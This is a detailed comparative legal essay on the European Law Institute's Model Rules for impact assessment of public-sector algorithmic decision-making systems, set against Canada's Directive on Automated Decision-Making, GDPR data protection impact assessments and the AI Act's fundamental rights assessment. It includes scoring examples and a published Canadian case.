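# The European Law Institute's Model Rules on Algorithmic Impact Assessment Compared with Canada's Directive, the GDPR and Other Regimes

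## What the Model Rules are and what they are compared with

The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) are sixteen articles written as a statute. A public authority subject to them would have to study the likely effects of certain computer systems, and publish the results, before using those systems to make or prepare its decisions. The rules are only a proposal, because the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit body in Vienna, can draft laws but has no power to enact them. The systems need not involve artificial intelligence. The term "algorithmic decision-making system" covers any computational process that makes a decision or supports a human who makes it, so it can include a plain set of if-then rules for sorting benefit claims as well as a trained model.

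In an impact assessment, whoever plans an action studies its likely effects on people and their surroundings while they can still change or drop the plan. The United States first wrote the idea into law in 1969, for federal projects that affect the environment. Legislators and officials later extended it to privacy and human rights, and more recently to algorithms.

Government use of algorithms raises a problem that private use mostly does not, because people cannot take a tax return or a disability claim to another government. A customer who distrusts one bank's credit-scoring software can try another bank, but government is "the only game in town", as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin put it in its commentary on the Model Rules. Faults can also spread further. A caseworker with poor judgement affects only the files he or she handles, but when a ministry replaces hundreds of separate judgements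 with one central system, a fault in that system can affect every file. The ELI drafters call this the systemic impact, and they want authorities to examine it as well as the effect in the individual case.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the harm that can result. The tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay their benefits, which for some families meant tens of thousands of euros. A self-learning risk model helped choose which applications officials examined, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. The software was only part of the cause, because officials also read the benefit rules so strictly that a small mistake could cost a family a whole year's allowance. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

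*Aligning Algorithmic Regulation and the Rule of Law* reports that EU member states have begun to use such systems for tasks including tax-fraud investigations, welfare allocation, risk assessments of children's well-being and the profiling of criminals. Policy Options' *Carney’s AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026) cites immigration errors and social-assistance breakdowns as early failures. Loi, Mätzener and colleagues turned to impact assessment as the remedy at about the same time as ELI. Their *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* (2021) presents an assessment tool for public authorities, designed for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch.

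### Who wrote them, and for whom

The European Law Institute (ELI) was founded in 2011. Its president told the association of European land registries, ELRA (2025), that ELI consults a network of roughly 1,800 individual and 180 institutional members. The project on public administration ran from May 2020 to February 2022, according to ELI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Public Administration*. Marek Wierzbowski, a Polish lawyer and professor, chaired a team of nine. The three reporters, who led the drafting, were the French administrative judge Marc Clément and two law professors, Paul Craig from the United Kingdom and Jens-Peter Schneider from Germany.

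The team also had a computer scientist, Daniel Le Métayer, but it was mainly a lawyers' project. Le Métayer attended one of seventeen team meetings, according to the attendance lists that the European Law Institute printed with the rules, and the team wrote that it lacked the technical expertise to decide how much weight to give each question in its screening questionnaire. The team took outside advice from an advisory committee whose members included judges, researchers from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and a digital policy adviser at the Council of Europe.

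The ELI Council, the Institute's governing body, approved the draft on 22 January 2022. The European Law Institute's *Council Decision CD 2022/2* (2022) required a vote of the members before publication. The members had evidently approved the draft by 4 March, because Monckton Chambers' *Philip Moser QC on Advisory Committee as ELI adopts Model Rules* (2022) announced its adoption that day.

The drafters wanted a text that any state could enact, inside or outside the EU. They therefore avoided relying on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, but tried to stay compatible with it. Partly for the same reason, they did not refer directly to the list of high-risk uses in the EU's draft AI Act. They also kept the provisions on access to courts general enough for different legal systems. As a result, an adopting legislature still has a good deal to write, including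 the lists of systems that always or never need an assessment, which the drafters left blank because they considered them a political matter.

The European Law Institute's reporters had no doubt that the EU could impose the Model Rules on its own institutions. They thought it was harder to say whether the EU also had the competence to impose them on national authorities, and they left that question open. As a fallback, they asked for clauses in the AI Act that would let member states pass such rules themselves.

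### The procedure, and why it ends in a report

The authority that wants to use a system, which the Model Rules call the implementing authority, first checks the two lists. If the system is on neither, the authority fills in a short questionnaire (the screening), and a result of at least substantial risk triggers a full assessment. The authority may then decide, with or without outside advice, which issues deserve the most attention (the scoping). Next it writes a report on the system's purpose, performance, effects, safeguards and legality. For a high-risk system, an independent expert board audits that report, and the public then gets at least 30 days to comment. The authority considers the comments from the board and the public in an extended report and gives its final opinion there, with reasons. It publishes the finished report online and may then deploy the system. After deployment,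 the authority reviews the system when there are signs of unforeseen harm, and otherwise after six months and every two years after that.

The assessment "results in a report and not a licence", the reporters wrote, so no one grants permission at any stage. An authority that skips a mandatory assessment acts illegally, but one that completes it properly remains free to use the system, whatever the report contains. The report must include a reasoned statement on whether the use is legal, but that statement is not binding. Data protection law, administrative law and other laws continue to apply unchanged.

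The second principle behind the Model Rules, which follows from the first, is that they set no material standards, meaning substantive requirements such as a minimum accuracy or a guaranteed explanation. Article 6 lists many things to assess, including transparency, data quality and human oversight, but an authority that cannot or will not meet one of these criteria can give its reasons in the report and go ahead. The European Law Institute gives the example of an authority that finds full transparency technically impossible or too expensive. Supervisory authorities, the courts and the public then have to judge whether the use is acceptable.

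The rules are limited in scope for two reasons. Schneider (2022), in *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems*, told a conference organised by European Commission departments that the rules were meant to balance the spread of AI in administration against risk management, which brings "some degree of bureaucracy". The second reason was tactical. Because an assessment creates no substantive rules and does not affect the production or marketing of AI, the reporters could tell the EU that national laws of this kind would put no undue burden on the common market.

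The weakness is that an authority could publish a damning report on its own system and start using it the next day. The drafters were relying on public exposure, and the embarrassment and political pressure it brings, to make that rare. That seems a reasonable expectation for a benefits system in a country with an active press and well-funded advocacy groups, but less reasonable for an obscure tool that few people will ever read about.

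### The other regimes, by legal force

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal policy that the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee overseeing how the federal government is run, issued to government departments. AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, gives 1 April 2019 as its effective date and 1 April 2020 as the deadline for compliance. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it binds about 97 federal institutions. These do not include the armed forces or the Canada Revenue Agency, whose founding statute puts it outside the Directive's scope. The Directive does not apply to provinces or cities.

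Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department that breaks the Directive faces whatever measures the Treasury Board finds appropriate under the Financial Administration Act. The Board can easily change this kind of policy and has done so several times, most recently in June 2025, at the end of a fourth review. IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*, a note from an advertising trade body, described that update as a possible preview of rules for the private sector.

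The Directive centres on a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), which sorts systems into four impact levels. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level determines which safeguards a department must put in place, including how far humans must take part in the decisions. Under ELI's Model Rules, a high score brings more scrutiny of the report but no changes to the system itself. The Directive therefore places stronger demands on the system, even though it has the weaker legal status. This contrast is drawn from comparing the two texts and was not made by the ELI drafters.

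The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the oldest binding duty in the comparison. Since 2018, Article 35 of the GDPR has required one in every member state, from companies as well as public bodies, wherever the processing of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The ELI drafters contrast their rules, which apply whether or not a system handles personal data, with Article 35, which in their view concentrates on risks and leaves out benefits, effects on society and the environment, and effects on the authority's own staff. So that authorities don't have to do the same work twice, Article 3 of the Model Rules lets them use a DPIA as part of the ELI report.

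The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) did not exist when ELI was writing. The Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021, which ELI had at the time, contained no such duty, and ELI presented its case-by-case assessments as a complement to the proposal. The duty entered the Act during the legislative process, as Article 27 of the regulation that the EU passed in 2024. It is legally binding but covers only some users of AI. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from a Spanish consumer federation, describes them as public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk AI, together with users of AI for credit scoring and insurance. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date the duty would begin to apply.

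### What the drafters borrowed

Very little in the Model Rules is new, and the drafters were open about it. Under most of the articles they listed the texts they had worked from:

| Part of the Model Rules | Main sources the drafters list |
|---|---|
| Screening (Article 4) | Environmental Impact Assessment Directive; GDPR, Article 35; Canada's Directive |
| Scoping (Article 5) | Environmental Impact Assessment Directive; German environmental assessment act |
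| Report (Article 6) | Draft AI Act; GDPR, Article 35; Environmental Impact Assessment Directive; EU expert group's assessment list; Council of Europe papers; Canada's Directive |
| Expert audit (Article 10) | EU expert group's ethics guidelines; Environmental Impact Assessment Directive; Canada's Directive; British and German proposals on auditing |
| Public participation (Article 11) | Environmental Impact Assessment Directive; ReNEUAL Model Rules |
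| Publication (Article 13) | Environmental Impact Assessment Directive; German environmental assessment act |
| Review (Article 14) | GDPR, Article 35(11); draft AI Act |
| Supervisory authority (Article 15) | GDPR; EU directive on data protection in policing; draft AI Act |
| Complaints and courts (Article 16) | Aarhus Convention |

The Model Rules take their basic structure from environmental law. Under Directive 2011/92/EU, the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, some projects, such as nuclear power stations and express roads, always need an assessment, and member states decide whether others do. The Model Rules base their screening, scoping and public consultation on this directive, as well as their definition of "the public". The right to go to court is modelled on the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on environmental information, participation and access to justice.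 The two forms of consultation, in writing online and at a hearing, come from the ReNEUAL rules, a 2014 model code for EU administrative procedure.

Under the environmental scheme, someone who wants to build a power station needs consent from a public authority, which must take the assessment into account before giving it. The Model Rules adopt the assessment but not the consent requirement, so the body that wants the system also writes the report and makes the decision. An expert board adds some independent scrutiny, but only for high-risk systems, and it can only comment.

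The drafters took from Canada the idea of a multiple-choice screening test in which each answer carries points, and some of the criteria for judging an impact, such as how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. They worked from the Directive as it stood in October 2021, and it has been amended twice since. The duty to review a system after deployment comes partly from the GDPR, which requires a controller to carry out a review when the risk changes. The fixed intervals for review are ELI's own suggestion, and the drafters expected legislatures to adjust them.

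The European Law Institute says it based the report's questionnaire on the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, with additions and changes. The list is a self-assessment checklist published in 2020 by an expert group that the Commission appointed. In the standard version, 15 of the 36 numbered questions have footnotes that refer to the expert group, which gives a rough indication of how much comes from the list. Many of the other questions, such as those on the right to be heard, staff acceptance and the system's administrative task, concern matters specific to public administration. The team did not test whether these were the best questions, and wrote that a reasoned evaluation of the many existing questionnaires was outside the project's scope.

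### Uptake

There is no sign that any legislature has adopted the Model Rules or drawn on them. The European Law Institute's project page, which would be likely to mention this, offers a Polish translation but names no country that has used the text. The closest candidate for influence is Article 27 of the AI Act, which gives public bodies a broadly similar duty. Nothing ties the article to ELI, however, and the European Parliament, academics and civil society groups were all pressing for a fundamental rights assessment while the Act was being negotiated.

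Canada's Directive has had more influence abroad than the Model Rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* says that public bodies in other jurisdictions have drawn on it as a best practice. The Canadian government is describing its own policy there, but ELI's screening questionnaire shows that the influence is real. Canadian departments have also had to complete and publish assessments of working systems for years, so the Directive has a record that outsiders can examine. No authority has yet had to apply the Model Rules, so their merits have to be judged from the text.

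## Which systems must be assessed, and how risk is scored

On paper, the Model Rules have a wider scope than any of the other regimes. They bind public authorities at EU, national, regional and local level, as well as private bodies that carry out public functions. They also give "decision" an unusually broad meaning. According to the European Law Institute's comments, it covers official warnings, surveillance that the person watched never learns about, and policy changes, such as installing cameras where an algorithm has detected more crime. A system stays in scope even if a human signs the final decision, because the drafters thought that software which prepares the data or proposes an answer can strongly influence the official who signs.

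Courts are the main exception. The Model Rules apply to them only in their administrative work, because the rules let a supervisory authority investigate the bodies that use a system, and that power would conflict with the independence of judges. The drafters would have liked courts to assess their software too, and thought that a tool for predicting reoffending could affect people at least as much as any system a ministry uses. A legislature that wants to cover courts' judicial work would have to adapt the rules.

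### What the Directive leaves out

Canada's Directive has more conditions. According to the Government of Canada, one of the roughly 97 federal institutions must be using the system and must have developed or bought it after 1 April 2020. The system must replace or assist human judgement, and it must make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It must also be in production, which includes a pilot with real applicants but not a test on sample data.

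A program that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age falls outside the Directive, since it applies a fixed rule and replaces nobody's judgement. The Model Rules cover it because it makes a decision, though it would probably not need a full assessment. The crime cameras are a more serious case. The Directive does not cover systems that support policy decisions, so a Canadian department could choose where to put the cameras without an AIA. Both texts cover software that only helps an official. Under the Canadian guide, this includes tools that summarise a client's file, estimate the probability of fraud or filter job applicants.

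An older system comes under the Directive only when a department significantly modifies it. Using it on a new group of clients counts as such a change, but a security patch does not. The Model Rules have no cut-off date, but they tie the duty to assess a system to its deployment. When the legislature adds systems to the mandatory list, it decides whether those already in use need an assessment.

The version of the Directive that the ELI drafters used excluded national security systems altogether (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021). These systems are still formally outside the Directive, but the current guide tells departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. The 2023 text also excluded officers who report to Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*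 (2024), a draft for the 2025 revision, proposed deleting the list of these officers and encouraging bodies outside the Directive to follow it as good practice.

The largest gap in coverage is in tax administration. The ELI Model Rules would put tax authorities' systems on the mandatory list, but the Directive does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency. The agency also pays Canada's child benefit, so a Canadian system like the Dutch childcare benefits model could fall entirely outside the Directive.

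### When data protection law requires an assessment

A DPIA depends on personal data. If the system for placing cameras used only anonymous crime counts, the authority would not need a DPIA, but the Model Rules would still apply. Where there is personal data, the processing must also be likely to create a high risk. Article 35(3) of the GDPR names three cases that always qualify:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
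- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, or of data on criminal convictions
- large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

For other cases, the EU's data protection regulators issued guidelines in 2017 with nine criteria, including scoring people, combining datasets, handling the data of vulnerable people and using new technology. Processing that meets two of them will usually need a DPIA. A model that scores benefit claimants would normally meet at least two. National data protection authorities must also publish a list of processing that always needs a DPIA, and may publish a list of processing that never does. The ELI rules also use both kinds of list, but would have legislatures fill them in.

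Article 35(10) of the GDPR contains an exemption that matters mostly to public bodies. When a law regulates a specific kind of processing, and the legislature's impact assessment for that law included a DPIA, the authority need not carry out another unless the member state requires it. But an assessment made while a bill is being drafted can hardly cover the training data or error rates of software that a ministry buys three years later. The Model Rules let an authority reuse earlier documents, but it must still produce its own report.

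The GDPR does not cover national security or police work on crime. A separate EU directive covers that police work and has its own DPIA duty.

### How the Model Rules sort systems

An authority first checks whether a system is listed in Annex 1, which covers systems that always need an assessment, or Annex 2, which covers exempt systems. Some Annex 1 systems are always high risk, and the authority must still determine the risk level of the others. For systems on neither list, the authority uses the screening questionnaire in Annex 3 to classify the risk as low, substantial or high. Low-risk systems need no assessment, substantial-risk systems need one, and high-risk systems need one with an expert audit and public consultation.

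Although the drafters left both lists blank, they suggested some entries. For Annex 1 they proposed facial recognition, systems that determine eligibility for social security, and some predictive policing. They recommended starting from the high-risk list in the draft AI Act, although they noticed that it omitted rail traffic, air traffic and telecommunications. They encouraged legislatures to go beyond that list, because the AI Act also applies to private companies and must avoid overburdening them. Annex 2 could include spell-checkers, antivirus software, common chatbots, and products such as driverless cars that safety law already regulates. It could also include national security systems, but sparingly, since the Model Rules already protect secrets.

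The drafters did not set the points for the questionnaire either. They wrote that they lacked technical expertise, practical experience with public-sector AI, and the political legitimacy to decide what should count for more. As a rule of thumb, they suggested only that concerns about discrimination should weigh heavily and that transparency measures that mainly help experts should weigh less. A legislature could therefore adopt all sixteen articles but set the threshold for substantial risk so high that hardly any systems would be assessed.

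The Model Rules and the AI Act define "high risk" differently. The Act classifies certain products and areas of use as high risk, and the FRIA duty depends on that classification. ELI wanted each system to be judged in its context. Under the Model Rules, software for checking tax returns could therefore be high risk even if it contains no AI, and a harmless tool in a sensitive field could be low risk unless the legislature had listed it.

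The authority must also reconsider the risk level after writing its report, so that the level reflects the full investigation. This is sensible, but Article 9 requires the expert audit only if the system is on the "always high risk" list or the authority itself concludes that the risk is high. An authority that wants to avoid an audit therefore has a reason to conclude that the risk is only substantial.

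Article 1(4) lets an authority use a system before assessing it, but only if there is an imminent public emergency, delay would significantly harm the system's purpose, and the risk of skipping the assessment does not outweigh the risk of waiting. The drafters had in mind contact tracing and vaccination appointments during the Covid-19 pandemic, and ruled out general threats of crime or terrorism. The authority must start the assessment immediately after it begins using the system.

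### How Canada's questionnaire produces a level

ELI's questionnaire determines whether an authority must carry out an assessment. In Canada, every system within the Directive's scope needs an AIA, however harmless it is, and the score determines only the system's impact level.

The version of the AIA that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described in May 2026 has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (what a department has done to reduce the risk). An earlier version had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

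| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The points from the risk questions add up to the raw impact score. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum (at least 62 of 77 points), the tool takes 15% off the raw score. It then expresses the result as a percentage of the maximum raw score, 169. Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

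Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, the score falls by 15% to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but a Level II system may decide without direct human involvement.

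The same is very probably true under the 2025 text. In its draft of the revision, the Government of Canada kept the distinction between Levels II and III but added that, at the lower levels, humans should take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. The Secretariat's 2026 page still lists human involvement among the requirements that can increase with the impact level.

### What the points reward

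The Canadian reduction is all or nothing. A department with 61 mitigation points gets no reduction, and one with 77 gets no more than one with 62. The reduction lowers the impact level only for systems in the lower part of a band. A raw score of 110, for example, falls to 93.5, or 55%, which is still Level III. The points can come from any of the measures, and those other than consultation are worth up to 67, so a department could earn the reduction without consulting anyone.

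A more basic problem is that adding up points lets mild answers dilute severe ones. A system that received the maximum on all 20 impact questions, which cover matters such as rights, health, income and whether the decision can be undone, would get 52 points from them. That is 31% of the total, which puts it at Level II. A real system would get points elsewhere too, but the score could still understate a grave effect on people if the technology and data were simple. Questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about impact. ELI's questionnaire would have the same weakness, but Annex 1 lets legislatures avoid it by listing systems that need an assessment whatever their score. Article 35(3) similarly sets out three cases that always require a DPIA, but the Directive has no such list.

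Departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer. If the department in the example did not know the answers to two risk questions worth four points each, its raw score would be 82 instead of 90, and 82 falls in Level II even without any mitigation. The understatement should be temporary, because departments complete the AIA at the start of design and again before production, when they ought to know more, but the scoring does not penalise a department that still does not know.

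ELI's sample questions subtract points for each safeguard separately, so they have no threshold like the Canadian 80%. An irreversible impact adds at least three points, a secret algorithm adds at least one, and consulting the affected communities about the meaning of fairness subtracts one. Only measures beyond what could reasonably be expected should earn a deduction, whereas Canada's AIA gives credit for fairly ordinary record-keeping. The ELI samples are only sketches, and one describes a scale "from 1 to 5" but gives 0 as its lowest value. They still show what the drafters wanted to encourage.

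The largest deduction, ten points, applies when another authority has already assessed the same system under the Model Rules. With the sample values, it would lower the score of a secret algorithm with irreversible effects, whose owner had consulted the community, from 3 to −7. The drafters said the exact number should depend on the maximum score, but they wanted this deduction to outweigh any single question because they thought a system becomes less risky once it is widely used.

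That is doubtful as a general rule, though it makes sense for a small town buying the same parking-permit software as fifty others. The sample question covers only whether another authority carried out an assessment, so a system with a damning report would get the same ten points as one with a good report. The approach is also hard to reconcile with the drafters' own worry about systemic impact, since a hidden fault does more harm when many offices share the software. Canada takes almost the opposite approach. Under the Government of Canada's guide, giving an older system to another department for a different service counts as a modification that can bring the system under the Directive.

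### A published example

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how a real system was scored using version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire. Officials who run Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit, must recalculate a claim when new information arrives, and they receive about 300,000 of these tasks a year. The department trained a model on past claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme could then close the cases predicted to have no change, with staff checking a random sample of them, and concentrate on the rest.

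The system had a raw score of 30 and was rated Level I. Its mitigation score of 29 was too low to reduce the raw score. Questions about data accounted for 18 of the 30 points. Questions about possible effects on rights, equality and dignity, health, economic interests and the environment accounted for five points in total, because the department chose "little to no impact" each time.

Its explanations are thin. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog three times to explain why the effects would be brief and reversible, and why rights and equality would hardly suffer. It did identify the worst case, in which the model marks a claim as unchanged although the claimant is owed more money. It also reported that the model had an accuracy rate of 90% for unchanged claims, which could mean either that 90% of the claims it marks as unchanged really are, or that it finds 90%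 of the unchanged claims. Only the first reading would give a limit on how many people might lose out.

The department also answered that the system connects to other IT systems, which added four risk points. It later answered that the information is used in a closed system with no such connections, which added one mitigation point. The contradiction did not affect the level, but it shows that the scoring does little to catch careless answers.

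### The argument about numbers

In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, an article for the research group World Privacy Forum, Kaye (2024) warns that scores can create their own risks. People may make errors or misread the result, especially when the tool comes with little guidance, and reducing a legal idea such as discrimination to a number can remove its context. Kaye lists the AIA among several tools that organisations use to rate their own systems.

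Two officials at the Treasury Board Secretariat explained to Kaye why Canada uses points. Dawn Hall said that points tie the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. The team sets the value of each question by its importance relative to the others, and adjusts the scoring when it adds new questions. Benoit Deshaies acknowledged that the assessments vary in quality, but said they had improved over five years. IT departments had often completed the early ones, and he thought technical staff without a background in law or human rights may not be equipped for the task. Both officials recommended mixed teams. Departments do not have to work with the Secretariat's staff on an AIA, though Deshaies thought the results were more robust when they did.

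This is a good argument for having levels, but a weaker one for adding everything together. A mixed team would probably have written better explanations for the Employment Insurance system, but it would still have used a tool in which a good audit log can help offset a serious effect on someone's income.

The tool that Loi and colleagues designed for AlgorithmWatch uses two checklists instead of a summed score. An authority first goes through a short checklist to find out whether the system raises ethical issues that call for more transparency. If it does, the authority answers a second, longer checklist and writes a transparency report. Without a sum, a safeguard in one area cannot cancel a concern in another. But the authority also gets no fixed level that a government could use to trigger a rule like Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision.

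## What must happen before a system is used

Suppose a ministry wants to use a high-risk trained model to choose which benefit claims officials should inspect for fraud. Under the Model Rules, the ministry would have to write a report, submit it to experts and the public, and then justify its decision. In Canada, a department must meet conditions that become stricter as the impact level rises. In an EU member state, the ministry already needs a DPIA, and from December 2027 it will probably also need a FRIA.

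### Getting the facts from the supplier

An authority that buys software often knows little about how the supplier made it. Article 7 of the European Law Institute's rules therefore obliges the supplier to provide whatever information, documents and demonstrations the authority needs for its report. The two must also set up a joint project team whose members know enough to recognise bias and malfunctions. They must record what they tell each other, partly to help establish later who was responsible for a fault. The authority's own staff run the final tests on the equipment they will use, and include the results in the report. Companies that supply data have the same duties as the software supplier, and the authority must write all these requirements into its contracts.

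This suits a ministry that commissions its own fraud model. It works less well for a small town that licenses a finished product from a large company, because the product has already been designed and trained and the town has little power to demand special terms.

The GDPR gives authorities less help. Article 28 requires a company that processes personal data for an authority to assist with the DPIA, but a company that only sells the software without handling the data has no such duty. Canada deals with the problem through licences. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text, a department using proprietary software must obtain every released version and keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it.

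Scoping is optional. An authority can ask the supervisory authority that the Model Rules would create to carry it out, but must then give reasons if it departs from the result. Scoping only sets priorities, so it cannot be used to leave an item out of the report. The result does not bind the supervisory authority when it later examines the report.

### What goes into the ELI report

Article 6 begins with a description of how the system's makers developed it, what data they trained it on, which public task it serves and which other systems it exchanges data with. The authority then assesses how well the system performs that task. One reason for this assessment is that some authorities adopt software uncritically and waste money on it. In the questionnaire that accompanies Article 6, the authority has to explain why the system would be better than current practice and say whether people could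 game it.

It must also explain how it ensures sufficient accuracy, precision and sensitivity, which the drafters define in footnotes. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly. Precision is the share of flagged cases that deserved the flag, and sensitivity is the share of cases deserving a flag that the system finds. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent and the ministry's model flags 500, of which 150 are fraudulent:

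- Accuracy is 96%, because the model is right about 150 fraudulent claims and 9,450 honest ones.
- Precision is 30%, because 350 of the 500 flagged claimants did nothing wrong.
- Sensitivity is 75%, because the model misses 50 of the 200 fraudulent claims.

A model that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 98%, so readers can learn very little from the accuracy figure alone. With ELI's definitions, readers of the Canadian Employment Insurance assessment would have known what its 90% figure meant. Article 6 also covers accuracy across groups. In the Dutch childcare case, this would have given officials a reason to check whether the model wrongly flagged parents without Dutch citizenship more often than others.

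The section on impact has three parts. One covers individual rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and the right to good administration, which means being heard, seeing one's file and receiving reasons. Another covers democracy, society and the environment. The last covers the authority itself, particularly whether its staff will accept the system, have the skills to use it, and trust it too much or too little. With the fraud model, an official who treated every flag as proof of guilt would make a wrongful accusation for each of the 350 false alarms.

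After the impacts, the assessment covers safeguards such as human oversight, data quality, security, explanations for the people affected, and redress. Finally, the authority must judge whether the use is necessary and proportionate, whether there are reasonable alternatives, and whether the use is legal. The drafters avoided the term "cost-benefit analysis" because they feared that authorities would focus on economic efficiency. They put the legality check last so that authorities would consider all the effects before checking compliance.

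The questionnaire is least helpful for these final judgements. The standard version has no questions on proportionality, alternatives or legality, only the wording of Article 6. The extended version also has no question on legality, but it requires the authority to say whether it considered a solution without algorithms and why the risks are acceptable. Those are probably the two most useful questions in either version, and a legislature that adopted the standard version would lose them.

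An authority can depart from the questionnaire, for example to use one written for its own sector, but it must give reasons for any substantial change. It must also write its report for the public, with a plain summary if the report contains details most people could not follow.

### How much of this a DPIA already covers

Article 35(7) of the GDPR sets a much shorter minimum. A DPIA must contain at least:

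- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes
- an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects, the people whose data the authority handles
- the measures planned to deal with those risks and to show compliance with the GDPR.

The ELI Model Rules draw a real contrast with the GDPR over benefits, but the difference is smaller than it looks. A model that finds hardly any fraud cannot be necessary for finding fraud, so an authority that takes the GDPR's necessity requirement seriously has to ask whether the system works. However, the GDPR does not require the authority to consider how to get more public benefit from the system.

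A DPIA covers more than privacy, although the Model Rules also contrast it with their own assessment over effects on society, the environment and the administration itself. The EU's data protection regulators wrote in their 2017 guidelines that "rights and freedoms" may also include free speech, freedom of movement and the prohibition of discrimination. A DPIA for the fraud model should therefore address discrimination against foreign parents and the harm to families who lose money they are owed.

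Even on this broad reading, a data centre's energy use is not a risk to a data subject's rights, and neither is a gradual loss of skill among caseworkers, at least until it leads to bad decisions. Effects on elections or public debate are harder to classify, because they can harm everyone a little without seriously affecting any one data subject. The drafters' contrast therefore holds for collective and internal effects, but the two assessments can cover nearly the same individual rights.

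Kaminski and Malgieri (2021) argued for a demanding reading of Article 35 in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*. The GDPR regulates automated decisions partly by giving individuals rights, such as the right to information about a decision, and partly by making organisations manage risk across a whole system. Kaminski and Malgieri argued that the DPIA connects the two. An organisation carrying one out has to investigate how its system works and whom it affects, and it can use the results to produce "multi-layered explanations", from a general account of the system to the reasons for one person's result. They acknowledged that the DPIA had shortcomings and called for a model algorithmic impact assessment under the GDPR.

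If they are right, a conscientious EU authority could do much of ELI's assessment under existing law, at least where the system uses personal data. But many officials would also accept a DPIA that treats the model as just another database, and the four required elements do little to prevent this. ELI's long list is harder to misread because it requires an authority to write something about accuracy across groups, even if nobody there had thought of it.

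### Outside scrutiny

For a high-risk system, the supervisory authority appoints an expert board through an open procedure to audit the ELI report. Nobody with links to the implementing authority or its suppliers may sit on the board. The experts can inspect the source code and the training and test data, and can try out the system, but their main task is to judge whether the report is accurate and complete. The Model Rules do not require a full audit of the system, partly to save time.

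Canada requires outside review at a lower level of risk but is less strict about who does it. Under the 2023 text, which the Treasury Board revised in June 2025, a department must consult at least one qualified expert at Levels II and III and at least two at Level IV. It must also publish the review or a plain-language summary. The reviewers examine the system as well as the paperwork, but the department chooses them, and they may work for another government body or for a contractor that the department pays. The department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, but the journal's referees may not know the relevant law, such as benefits law.

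At the higher levels, Canada also requires a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a federal method for studying how a measure affects people of different genders and identities. The analysis must cover the software, the data and the decision, along with steps to address any risks found. ELI's questionnaire lists many more grounds of discrimination, but the authority may answer in a few sentences.

Under the GDPR, the authority must ask its data protection officer for advice. Nearly every public body has to appoint this specialist, who may not take instructions on how to do the job but usually works for the authority. The authority must also seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", though it may limit this to protect commercial or public interests. The 2017 guidelines recommend that an organisation record its reasons when it consults nobody, so an authority can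 avoid public comment fairly easily.

The ELI Model Rules require a public consultation of at least 30 days on a high-risk system, covering both the report and the expert audit. The authority must make sure that the people specifically affected can take part, and it must also consult other public bodies concerned, such as the data protection authority. A public hearing is optional. In Canada's AIA, consultation earns points but is not compulsory.

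ELI's consultation comes late, however. The draft report already contains the results of the final tests, so the authority has normally built or bought the system by the time the public sees it. Article 11 provides for "early and effective" participation, and according to the drafters' comments, the assessment should start early enough to allow real changes. Both are hard to achieve when the public is consulted last. The authority may consult representatives of the public during scoping, when changes would be cheaper, but does not have to.

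A smaller problem is the order of events. The Model Rules let an authority wait until after the public consultation to answer the experts' objections. The authority can then draw on the public's comments, but people may have commented without knowing whether it meant to fix the faults the experts found.

### Who can say no

The Model Rules leave the decision to use a system to the implementing authority alone. Even the supervisory authority should have no power to challenge that decision after a proper assessment, "regardless of its result".

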